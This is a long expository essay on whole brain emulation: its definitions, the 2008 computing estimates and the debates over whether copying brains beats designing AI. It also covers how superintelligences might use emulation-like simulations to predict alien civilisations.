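# When whole brain emulation would matter: a route to human-level AI, or a tool for superintelligences predicting alien civilisations

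## Brain emulation, AI built from scratch, and the question of timing

Whole brain emulation, also known as mind uploading, means running a working copy of a brain on a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and turn the scan into software that behaves as that brain would have. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

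Writers on artificial intelligence have argued about whole brain emulation since the 1990s, and much of the argument is about its purpose. Some see it as an early route to human-level AI, because engineers who can copy a brain that already thinks can skip working out how thinking works. Others expect engineers to build human-level AI from scratch well before anyone can copy a brain. Emulation might then matter mainly after AI has far surpassed human ability, when such systems could use it to simulate how intelligent species arise around distant stars and what those species would build.

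### What counts as an emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation in a way the field still uses. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour, at some chosen level of detail.

Simulation and emulation can be defined formally for a system with state x(t), input I and output O, where x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs produce the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F also matches f, allowing for a relabelling of the states, so choosing G to make the outputs match is not enough for emulation.

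Requiring an emulation to behave exactly as the original brain would is too strict. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting state grow until the copy's behaviour diverges from the original's, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that brains contain chaotic dynamics. They settle for a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an emulation will do something the original might have done, though not exactly what it would have done.

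Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. An emulation would either recall the event or fail to, as the writer would.

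Building an emulation takes three things.

The first is a scan. Current methods involve preserving a dead brain chemically, slicing or expanding the tissue, and imaging it finely enough to see individual synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. The main product is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through what synapses.

The second is the neuron rules, which describe how a neuron responds to its inputs and how neurons and synapses change over time. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls this part "functionalization" and compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the learned numbers that make one network differ from another. The scan and the rules are each useless without the other. The rules operate on different timescales, as neurons respond to input within milliseconds, synapses strengthen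 or weaken over minutes to hours, and the wiring changes over days to weeks. A model with only the fast rules can process information but cannot learn or form new memories, and the memo's guess is that it would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

The last step is to run the model, which requires a large computer and some substitute for a body and its surroundings. A brain with nothing to sense or move has no behaviour to compare with the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that modelling the brain and some parts of the body will be enough.

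In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed the requirements for whole brain emulation as scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, and simulating the model. They left open how much of a neuron's function researchers can deduce from its image. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues added recording activity in living brains as a separate core capability, because inferring function from structure alone remains an unsolved problem.

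Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be modelled, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most experts thought emulation would require a level between four and six. These levels run from networks of spiking neurons to models that also track ion channels and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. This approach assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level above single atoms, the finer details stop affecting what happens at larger scales. Computers have this property, which is why one machine can emulate another without modelling the electrons, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack it too.

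They also distinguish several grades of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of a human. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned. Whole brain emulation in the strict sense, a model of a particular brain, is the individual kind.

### The other routes, and what they lead to

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares emulation with two alternatives. One is AI built from scratch, which he and others call de novo AI, where programmers devise algorithms that yield intelligence without copying any particular brain. Today's language models are in this category because, although they learn from text that humans wrote, no one scanned a human to make them.

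Brain-inspired AI, or neuromorphic AI, falls between whole brain emulation and AI built from scratch. Its designers study the brain and use some of its working principles without copying any particular person's brain. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Artificial neural networks draw some ideas from neuroscience, and Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between brain-inspired AI and true emulation.

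The middle category, brain-inspired AI, matters because work on emulation can lead to it. A project gathering the detailed facts needed for a complete emulation of one brain may first discover the principles needed for brain-inspired AI. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that this is almost unavoidable, since anyone trying to emulate a brain would come to understand its learning algorithms, and somebody would then use them to build a brain-like AI before the emulation was ready. Bostrom regards that as the worst of the three outcomes. According to The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, his reason is that people could build brain-inspired AI while only partly understanding it. Eth adds that it would lack the compassion and other human values that an emulated person would have.

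All three routes lead to human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Writers disagree about the threshold; Eth defines it as AI at least as smart as humans in most or all facets of intelligence. Superintelligence is a further step, which Bostrom (1998) defined in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The gap between the two could be short, but the debate over emulation needs both terms because an emulation that arrives after human-level AI may still arrive before superintelligence.

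### Ancestor simulations and origin simulations

The late use of emulation grew out of a different literature, on whether we ourselves might be living in a computer. Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. An ancestor simulation, in his sense, is one that a civilisation runs of its own past, with minds in it. As Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, restates the conclusion, at least one of three things is true:

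1. Almost all civilisations at our level of development go extinct before they reach technological maturity.
2. Almost all technologically mature civilisations lose interest in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in computer simulations.

The three alternatives follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a fraction f of civilisations at our level reach maturity, those that do run an average of N ancestor simulations each, and each simulation holds about as many people as the real history did. The simulated share of everyone with experiences like ours is then fN/(fN + 1). If only one civilisation in a thousand matures, but the mature ones average a million simulations, fN is 1,000 and the share is about 99.9%. For the share to be close to zero, fN must be far below one, so either f is tiny (the first alternative) or N is (the second). Bostrom says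 in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the argument does not establish which of the three is true.

The arithmetic does not require the simulators to be our descendants. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* that they are more likely to be aliens. Including aliens weakens the first two alternatives, because another civilisation could simulate creatures like us even if humanity died out or its descendants refused on ethical grounds to simulate anybody. But it also makes the argument looser, because Turchin and colleagues have to assume that technology makes computation plentiful everywhere, whereas Bostrom could point to the trend of computing on Earth.

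An origin simulation models how an intelligent species and its technology arise, in order to learn what superintelligence that species would produce. Aliens might run one to learn about a species they have never met, perhaps one too far away ever to observe. Tallinn (2012) suggested in *Why Now?* that superintelligences would want to find each other and would find light painfully slow, which would give them one motive to run such simulations.

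"Origin simulation" is a descriptive label, not an established term. The two closest existing terms both appear in Turchin and colleagues. A "singularity simulation" simulates the origin of the first AGI, whoever runs it. A "Fermi Simulation" is one that an alien intelligence runs to find out why it sees no other civilisations. By simulating many possible civilisations, it could estimate how often each kind occurs in the universe. An origin simulation, as defined here, has the same subject as a singularity simulation and a purpose close to that of a Fermi Simulation.

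The change of purpose affects how a simulation is designed and judged. Someone who simulates their own ancestors has to match historical records, such as those of the Roman Empire. No such records exist for unknown aliens, so someone simulating them wants many runs that show the spread of outcomes and roughly how likely each one is. A single faithful history would be of little use to them. An origin simulation also doesn't have to contain minds. It might represent whole societies by a few statistics and simulate neurons only where the statistics are inadequate, or never.

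Whole brain emulation begins with a brain to scan, and nobody can scan an alien they have never met. The general knowledge behind emulation could still carry over, namely the rules that govern neurons and the skill of judging which details of a brain a model can leave out. So when people say that emulation would help a superintelligence predict distant civilisations, they usually need something closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's species-generic emulation, and the superintelligence would have to guess what the species is like.

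### Which route is easier, and when emulation is worth most

It is easy to confuse two questions: which route to human-level AI is easier, and when emulation has most of its value.

Whole brain emulation would arrive at some date T if nobody made a special effort to hurry it, and having it at time t would have some value V(t). The claim that AI built from scratch is easier means that T falls after the arrival of human-level AI. It doesn't determine the shape of V, which could peak long before T, when nobody would have emulation, or long after.

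Surveys have tended to ask about emulation only as a route to human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, none of the respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors picked whole brain emulation, while 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence did. Respondents who didn't pick emulation could still have thought it would be very useful to a superintelligence.

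People who do take up the second question give quite different answers. The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which emulated workers do nearly all the labour because they cost less to rent than humans. As Eth points out, this presupposes that emulation comes long before AI built from scratch would otherwise have come. Eth grants that AI built from scratch will end up more powerful than emulations, but still wants emulation first because fast-thinking emulations of able and ethical people could then help make that AI safe. *Digital people could make AI safer* judges that emulation is a long way off while AI might be very close, but sees a possible early benefit from the neuroscience done along the way.

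The table crosses the two questions. "Early" means before superintelligence and "late" means after it.

| | Most of the value comes early | Most of the value comes late |
|---|---|---|
| **Emulation is easier than AI built from scratch** | Emulation arrives first and is the route to human-level AI, as in Hanson's economy of emulated workers. | Emulation arrives first but stays a research tool until superintelligences have the computing power for origin simulations. |
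| **Emulation is harder than AI built from scratch** | Emulation would be worth having early, but it misses its moment unless someone speeds it up or holds AI back. Eth's case for hurrying it still applies here. | AI built from scratch arrives first and leads to superintelligence, which then uses emulation to help predict distant civilisations. |

All four positions are coherent, but it is hard to find anyone who defends the top right one. It would suit someone who thought the first emulations would be too slow or too odd to be much use.

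The two answers are somewhat dependent on each other. If AI built from scratch comes first and is cheap, it takes over most of the work that emulations might have done, and the early part of V falls. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes this argument and concludes that any remaining case for emulation has to rest on something that specifically requires a human, such as a particular person's identity or values. The memo therefore belongs in the bottom row and rejects the left-hand cell, but it does not endorse the right-hand one. It covers only the period around the arrival of human-level AI, so its conclusion is compatible with emulation becoming very valuable later or never having much value.

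A position in the table also doesn't determine what anyone should fund, because the curve V describes finished emulations, while research programmes mostly produce unfinished ones. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research even though it accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, a view that belongs on the left side of the table. It argues that getting between 5% and 95% of the way would mostly give AI developers new capabilities, and that a project that makes real progress is far more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

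## 1994 to 2011: is copying a brain easier than designing a mind?

The early case for whole brain emulation began with doubts about AI. After nine years of AI research, Hanson (1994) suggested in *If Uploads Come First* that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever face. Hardware was improving quickly, so people might one day have computers as powerful as a brain and still have no idea how to write a mind to run on them.

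Hanson proposed emulation as a way to avoid having to write the missing software. Neuroscientists would learn to model small units of the brain, perhaps synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and then copy a whole brain unit by unit. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which requires a programmer to understand the program's language but not the program itself. He thought a good enough model of the units had to exist, because physics is local and brain states survive small disturbances, but he accepted that it might be hard to find.

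The copy is also already trained. An uploaded contract lawyer, to use Hanson's example, could start work as a contract lawyer, and a second copy would cost only the hardware. He expected this to attract a lot of private money.

Sandberg and Bostrom turned the idea into a research programme in 2008. They argued that knowing how a piece of cortex responds to signals is logically separate from knowing what it is for, and that an emulation needs very little of the second kind of knowledge. Its builders might succeed without learning how neurons produce intelligence, though they would still need enough theory to recognise which data matter and to test whether the model works. Sandberg and Bostrom also liked that emulation has a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear way to measure how far they were from success.

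*The Singularity and economic history* (2011) agreed that emulation was the most plausible near-term route to AI, because nature had already done so much to optimise the brain. It also said that emulation might well take more than 50 years, which suggests that people who held this view thought AI built from scratch was very remote.

### The 2008 estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom tried to work out when computers would be fast enough to emulate a brain. They considered eleven levels of detail, with a trade-off between computing power and understanding. Coarse models need little computing, but anyone who represents a brain region as a single module has to know what that region computes. The most detailed models require less insight, because the basic mechanics of molecules are familiar, but they have to track vastly more things.

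For each level, they multiplied the number of things to simulate by the operations each one needs per step and by the number of steps per second. Level 5, for example, divides neurons into short compartments and tracks the electrical state of each. That takes 10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ steps, or 10²² FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). They then estimated when a million dollars would buy that much computing. The price of a given amount of computing was falling tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers, so they gave each level two dates.

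| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual spiking neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages as well | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites as well | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
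| 7 | Proteins and gene expression as well | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes as well | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit in the cell as well | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

They gave no processing figures for the two coarsest levels or for the quantum level. The inputs they list for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸, but a factor of ten moves the dates by only about four to six years, far less than the choice of level does.

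A project with a billion dollars could buy the same computing power 11 years sooner on the supercomputer trend and 19 years sooner on the other. It could then buy enough for level 5 in 2022 on the first trend or 2049 on the second. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

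These dates cover only hardware, not scanning or the neuron rules, so the fact that 2022 passed without a human emulation is weak evidence against the arithmetic. Their judgement about bottlenecks looks shakier. They expected the main constraints to be raw computing power and money for automated scanning facilities. But according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, while having people check the traced neurons would cost $7–21 billion.

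### Is a brain like a program?

In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler accepted taking hints from the brain but found it absurd to think that scanning one would be the first route to intelligent machines. Some of his arguments are about how difficult emulation would be, and better microscopes and faster computers might overcome those difficulties. Others are about whether anyone would want an emulation or pay for one, and such advances can't create that demand.

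Tyler disputes the analogy between emulating a brain and porting software. Programmers write an emulator when it is simpler than the software they want to run on it. Tyler thinks the reverse is true of brains, because their large-scale structure mostly grows out of small parts organising themselves in response to an environment. In his view, the complexity therefore lies in the environment and the microstructure, and a brain emulator has to reproduce the microstructure. He adds that a brain has no clean division between the program and the machine that runs it.

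By the 2008 figures, recording which neurons connect in a human brain and the state of each connection takes roughly 8,000 terabytes at level 4. Neurons of the same type can share one set of rules, and even very elaborate rules would fill a tiny fraction of that space. So if complexity means quantity of information, most of it is in the scan, which is the opposite of what Tyler claims. A brain emulator would also be reusable. It could run any scanned brain, just as a games console emulator can run many games, which is part of what makes console emulators worth writing.

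But bytes are a poor measure of effort, because machines can collect a scan while people have to discover the rules neurons follow. Tyler's argument is much stronger as a claim about which research is hard. His point that the brain has no division between program and machine also still matters, because it raises the problem of what a modeller can safely leave out.

The writer Timothy B. Lee took up that problem in January 2011 in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*. He argued that one computer can emulate another because engineers wrote a specification of which details matter. Nobody wrote one for the brain, so modellers have to guess which details to drop, and Lee expected their small errors to compound as they do in weather forecasts.

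Hanson (2011), in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, replied that evolution had done something close to writing a specification. A brain's job is to process signals, and any signal processor has far more physical details than signals. To keep a reliable relation between inputs and outputs, it has to stop the irrelevant details from interfering. The idea can be put in symbols. Split the state of the brain into a part z that carries signals and a part w that contains everything else. If the brain is well decoupled, then

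z(t+1) ≈ h(I, z(t)),

where I is the input and the approximation holds for nearly any ordinary value of w. A modeller who finds z and h can forget about w. Nothing selected the weather for processing signals, so there is no reason to expect it to have such an h.

His evidence was that people can still do most jobs after a blow to the head, or while on drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. He also pointed to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which work without simulating the ear's biology in detail.

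The artificial ears are a bad example because, as Lee pointed out in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, nobody made them by scanning an ear. Engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century, and they built a new device that did the same job differently. If anything, that is a success for designing from scratch. Hanson answered that emulation needs only a decent signal-processing model of each cell type, that neuroscientists already had pretty good models of some types, and that they just had to model the rest. His position is consistent, but modelling the rest would take a lot of work.

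The drugs are better evidence, though a well-known case points the other way. When Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design electronic circuits on reprogrammable chips, he got a circuit that depended on stray electrical effects a human designer would have treated as irrelevant. So selection for a function doesn't guarantee a tidy separation between signals and everything else. Brains have probably had to be more robust than that circuit, since they must keep working through illness, injury and changes in body chemistry. Hanson later appealed to expert opinion in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, his response to the physicist Richard Jones, saying that brain scientists see familiar design principles as applying to evolved brains too.

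Even if Hanson is right about decoupling, that is only a reason to think that z and h exist. He conceded that nobody knows how many signal dimensions a brain has, and a brain with more of them is harder to emulate. His economic predictions also need only the equivalent of a human worker on mild drugs, which is a lower target than an emulation that keeps a person's memories and character.

Lee also argued that simulating a brain might never be computationally feasible, even with a perfect scan. He compared it to predicting how a protein folds, which he thought computers were unlikely to manage for an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. That comparison looks much weaker now, because in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately, although it learned from known structures and didn't simulate the chemistry step by step. Commenters on his post also noticed a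 flaw in his reasoning. The mathematical result he relied on concerns the hardest possible cases, which real proteins don't have to solve in order to fold. Brains run in real time on ordinary matter, so they don't have to solve those cases either.

### Does emulation need a conceptual breakthrough?

A decade later, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum questioned the promise that had made emulation attractive: that it needs only better engineering and no new ideas. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) argues that this is plausible only if a connectome is enough to reproduce a mind. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. Neuromodulators can switch an entire circuit on or off, and in the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system has about 300 neurons, every neuron and synapse is subject to them. Drugs can excite or calm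 a person within minutes, probably without altering the wiring.

Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two possibilities, and he doesn't claim to know which is true. The functions that make up a mind may depend on processes below the level of neurons, in which case builders need far more data and understanding than the optimists assumed. Or consciousness may depend on our particular biology, in which case no software copy would be conscious.

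The point about chemistry only partly works as an objection to the 2008 roadmap, because Sandberg and Bostrom never said that a wiring diagram would suffice. Their levels 5 and 6 include the chemistry Mandelbaum has in mind. They described modelling all the modulatory interactions as "probably crucial", counted more than 200 known neuromodulators, and expected researchers to find about 50 more transmitters. Hanson had warned in 1994 that a model which got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong would probably go mad.

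Still, including the chemistry means going from level 4 to level 6, which on the roadmap's figures multiplies the computing required by ten million and delays the date by 25 years on the faster trend or 45 on the slower one. It also requires a quantitative model of each chemical's effects, which Sandberg and Bostrom called a sizeable challenge. Whether that counts as a "conceptual breakthrough" or a great deal of ordinary neuroscience depends partly on how the term is defined. More funding may not speed this work up much, since Sandberg and Bostrom say that investment does less to close gaps in understanding than gaps in scanning or computing.

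Hanson and Mandelbaum both appeal to drugs and draw opposite conclusions, and I don't think the facts about drugs alone can settle it.

A mild drug slightly alters a person's system of neuromodulators, but the system still works. An emulation built from wiring alone would have no such system, which is a much bigger change than the one Hanson had in mind.

Mandelbaum's argument from consciousness is weaker. He suggests that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so if software can't feel, uploads may have no desires and therefore do no work. But an emulation by definition reproduces the causes of the original's behaviour. If the original brain would have sent signals to the hand to start typing, an accurate model sends the same signals, whether or not it feels anything. If an upload sat idle when the original would have worked, its builders must have left out one of those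 causes. Hanson made much the same point in 1994, writing that an upload must act as if it feels because it must act like the original brain.

In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Hanson judged two of the three main claims in Mandelbaum's paper true but long known, and the third false. He also complained that Mandelbaum calls emulation no more compelling than other routes to superintelligence without discussing any of them. This is fair, because showing that emulation is hard doesn't show that designing a mind is easier.

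### Birds and aircraft

Tyler's flight analogy does compare copying with designing. Engineers see from nature that something is possible, then find their own way to do it. They did not learn to fly by scanning birds, and a jet is not much like a bird. His similar examples are that water filters are not copies of kidneys, the Hoover Dam is not a scan of a beaver dam, and submarines don't closely resemble fish.

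This is hard to dispute as a record of engineering, but the examples are selective. People copy nature when copying is easy and they have no good alternative. Drug makers still get penicillin by growing mould, and fruit growers propagate apple trees from cuttings without a theory of what makes the apples taste good. So the analogy works only if the principles of intelligence are easier to find than a brain is to copy, which is the point in dispute. Hanson's 1994 argument was explicitly conditional on AI being hard.

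Beyond the analogy, Tyler offered only a remark about training. He accepted that an emulation would have the advantage of being already educated, but thought the advantage small because a machine that learns from internet data can train at high speed. Developers of language models later used roughly that approach, and AI built from scratch overtook emulation after 2012.

### Who would pay for it?

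Tyler's remaining arguments are about demand. He observed that machines have mostly made up for human weaknesses, and he expected economic pressure to steer the first powerful AI away from competing directly with people. An emulation would be a poor fit because it would have human strengths and weaknesses.

This is the least convincing part of the essay. Employers spend enormous sums on human labour, so a cheaper substitute would sell. In Hanson's model, the profit comes from direct competition. Investors lend an upload the price of its hardware, the upload copies itself, and the copies undercut everyone else in the trade until wages fall to the lowest level that any suitable upload will accept.

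Tyler is more persuasive about what large organisations want. He named search engine companies, hedge funds and the US National Security Agency as best placed to fund intelligent machines, and said they would prefer something enormous with superhuman abilities to one human-sized agent. He also doubted that anyone would buy a toilet-cleaning robot that wanted to be a television star. Hanson would answer that investors could look for the few people willing to do the work and copy only them. That may provide willing workers, but it doesn't make emulations easier to improve.

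The Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* develops this difficulty, although it favours emulation as a route. It calls copying without understanding "blind replication". Because the brain already exists, engineers can duplicate it without a theory of how it works, but they can't predict what will happen if they change it. A company could not tune such a product or easily patent it, and a government could not be sure it was safe. The essay therefore predicts that the first backer will be a rich individual who wants to be uploaded, and that firms and states will join in only if a rival has started. It suggests that the upload could address the lack of understanding by copying itself, altering the copy and observing the result.

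Tyler's last economic argument is that emulation attracts little funding because it "doesn't work" and so has no applications. Taken literally, that is wrong, because Sandberg and Bostrom list several uses for unfinished work. A complete parts list of a brain could help neuroscience as genome databases helped cell biology, and realistic virtual animals could replace some live ones in drug tests. Partial results could also feed into brain-inspired AI, which makes the research more attractive but also more worrying.

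Yet these uses don't pay for every part of the project. The computer industry improves processors for its own reasons, and research budgets support better microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom found much weaker support for the tasks specific to emulation, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and measuring a neuron's function from its image. They thought commercial investors would want solid demonstrations, a plausible route to profit and some assurance of owning the result. Tyler's argument still holds in a narrower form, since useful by-products can fund the early work without giving anyone a reason to finish the project.

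All of these buyers are humans or human-run organisations choosing between emulation and other ways to get intelligent work done. That choice matters much less once human-level AI exists. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted in 2008 that some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation would then disappear. They added that powerful AI could greatly speed up neuroscience and might help to develop emulation "for other purposes", but they did not say what those purposes were.

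## 2010 to 2012: superintelligences that simulate one another's origins

One such purpose came from people asking what extremely intelligent machines would do with extremely large computers. In *Dreams of AIXI* (2010), Jacob Cannell argued that such machines would run vast numbers of simulations whatever their goals, because they would predict the world by simulating it. In 2012 Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, proposed that superintelligences would simulate possible counterparts, along with the histories that produced them. Cannell was not among the six people Tallinn thanked for the ideas in his talk, so the two may have developed their ideas independently.

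### Prediction by running worlds

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The agent finds every computer program that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far. A program of length l bits gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. The agent then runs the programs forward to predict what happens next. No computer can carry out the full procedure, and a time-limited version is possible in principle but far too slow to be practical.

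Cannell noticed that one program that reproduces a physicist's observations is a simulation of the physicist's whole universe, including its people. An agent that ran all the programs would therefore create that universe as a side effect. He inferred that any intelligence close to the theoretical limit will use simulations detailed enough to contain conscious beings. He also assumed that intelligence and computing power will keep growing exponentially, and concluded that we almost certainly live in a simulation.

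AIXI shows that an agent with unlimited computing could predict by running whole worlds, but it doesn't follow that agents with limited computing would do the same, because they look for shortcuts. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses without simulating the Moon's rocks. A commenter on *Dreams of AIXI* objected that just listing the programs of a given length takes memory that grows exponentially with the length. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

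Cannell agreed that nobody would ever run AIXI. He still expected superintelligences to simulate, but unevenly, spending most of their computation on whatever matters most for the future. They would simulate the weather and the Earth's interior crudely, and human minds in much finer detail. They would deal with chance events by running a history many times and looking at the spread of outcomes. This view is more plausible than the one it replaced, and it gives superintelligences a reason to use something like brain emulation. But it is a forecast about which methods will be efficient, whereas the original argument was supposed to hold for every possible superintelligence.

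The same commenter denied that a simulated mind would be conscious. If that is right, we can't be living in a simulation of Cannell's kind, because we are conscious. The simulation would be equally useful as a forecast either way, since a planner wants to know what the aliens will do.

### Aliens looking backwards and forwards

Cannell sorted the simulations that might contain people like us into three classes:

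- **Posthuman historical:** our own descendants simulate their past. These are Bostrom's ancestor simulations.
- **Alien historical:** aliens reconstruct events that have already happened, and try to get the history right.
- **Alien future:** aliens run a young civilisation forward to see what it will become, often under some hypothetical action of their own.

He left out a posthuman future class because it would be inconsistent. Our descendants can exist only after our time, so our time is in their past.

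He expected the alien classes to be much larger than the posthuman one. Some stars in the Milky Way are more than 13 billion years old, nearly three times the age of the Sun, and life on Earth took about four billion years to get from simple cells to technology. If planets and life are common, another civilisation probably reached superintelligence long ago. That civilisation would spread through the galaxy, find planets with life, and simulate each one's future. It would then rate the civilisations it foresaw by its own ethical standards, and might prevent some and steer others.

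Cannell also guessed, without giving reasons, that alien future simulations would outnumber alien historical ones. One possible reason is that a forecast needs a separate run for each intervention being considered.

All this depends on life being common, and the evidence for that was weak. Cannell argued that our solar system looks ordinary in every respect anyone has measured, so we should assume it is ordinary in having life too. But any species that asks the question must live on a planet where life arose, however rare such planets are, so we can infer little from our own existence about how many other such planets there are.

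An alien future simulation is close to an origin simulation, because it is meant to find out what a young species will become. Unlike Tallinn's superintelligences, Cannell's aliens can visit the planet, so they know what to simulate and can act on the result.

### Why a superintelligence would simulate a stranger

Tallinn spoke at the 2012 Singularity Summit immediately after Hanson, whose topic MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists as the "Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds". The audience therefore heard about the early uses of simulated minds and then the late ones. Tallinn said that Hanson's scenarios needed a gradual transition to advanced AI, and that he himself would consider a sudden one. But he took one premise from Hanson, that a person running on different hardware would probably not notice any difference.

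Tallinn wondered why we live when we do. He said that if you win a lottery at odds of one in ten, you should be glad, but if the odds were 10⁻⁶⁰, you should assume that you have misunderstood the rules. Living just before superintelligence transforms the universe seemed to him like the second kind of win, because he estimated that the era afterwards would be at least a trillion trillion times as long as the era before. In *Em Econ, London Style*, Hanson announced a follow-up session at which Tallinn would speak about this "incredible coincidence".

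Tallinn approached the puzzle by counting experiences. Drivers often find themselves in the slow lane because slow lanes hold more cars, and people should likewise expect their experiences to be of a common kind. So he looked for something that would make lives like ours common. He assumed that computers can in principle reproduce any physical process, including brains, and that the universe is large enough to hold many regions that can never exchange signals.

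He acknowledged a difficulty with this, which is that in an infinite universe someone could pair off the rare experiences with the common ones and find equally many of each. He answered that people lose lotteries more often than they win them, so frequency must matter somehow. This gives a reason to want a theory of frequency in infinite universes but doesn't provide one.

He then asked what superintelligences would do once they had filled their part of the universe with computers. He thought they would want to find each other, even though light would seem slow to them. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours, sending a message to the nearest star and getting a reply would feel like eight and a half million years. Travel would waste energy, and superintelligences in regions far enough apart could never exchange signals.

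Tallinn's way round this was to treat a superintelligence as the result of a natural computation, performed by atoms knocking into one another. Talking to a superintelligence means examining and interacting with that result, which a second computer could reproduce somewhere more convenient. So a superintelligence could build an interactive copy of its counterpart at home and talk to that. If the counterpart did the same with an accurate copy of the first, each would get what it would have got from a real conversation.

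Two superintelligences that simulate each other face an infinite regress, because A's model of B must include B's model of A, which includes A's model of B, and so on. *Acausal normalcy* later argued that such agents would do better to write arguments or proofs about each other, which take less computation than nested simulations. This is a good reason to doubt that they would converse by simulation. The regress is less of a problem for a superintelligence that only wants to know what a distant civilisation is like, because it can stop the simulation before the aliens start simulating it.

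### The branching tree

A superintelligence that has never observed its counterparts doesn't know which ones to copy. Tallinn suggested that it search the space of possible minds by simulating many physically possible superintelligences in turn and choosing those that seem most interesting and useful to talk to.

Many of these superintelligences would share most of their past. Two from the same planet might differ only because of something that happened in the final year, and computing everything before that twice would be wasteful. So the searcher runs one history all the way to superintelligence, goes back a step, changes something and runs forward again. Then it does the same from two steps back, and so on. Programmers call this a tree search because the histories share a trunk and divide into branches.

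Simulating shared history only once can greatly reduce the amount of simulation needed. Suppose a history lasts 10,000 years and splits in two every year for the last 20, ending in 2²⁰, or about a million, different superintelligences. Simulating each of them from the beginning would take about 10.5 billion years of simulated history. Simulating the tree would take 9,980 years for the trunk and about 2.1 million for the branches, nearly 5,000 times less in total.

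Most of that simulated history lies close to the end. If every history splits into b branches at each step, there are bʲ versions of history running side by side after j steps. In a tree of n steps, the share of all simulated moments that falls in the last k steps is

(bⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ + … + bⁿ) / (1 + b + … + bⁿ) ≈ 1 − b⁻ᵏ.

If the number of branches doubles every year, half of all moments fall in the last year and about 97% (1 − 1/32) fall in the last five.

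The approximation holds only if the splitting starts early enough. In the example with 20 years of splitting, the last five years make up about 96% of simulated history. If the same 10,000-year history splits only during its last ten years, the branches total 2,046 years and the trunk 9,990, so the trunk makes up 83% of simulated history and the last five years only about 16%.

Tallinn described the crowding near the end as a traffic jam. If superintelligences all over the universe run searches like this one, they simulate huge numbers of twenty-first centuries, and nobody who finds themselves in one has reason to be surprised. *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* gives a more recent version of this answer, in which our era is worth simulating because it comes just before civilisations can commit themselves to deals.

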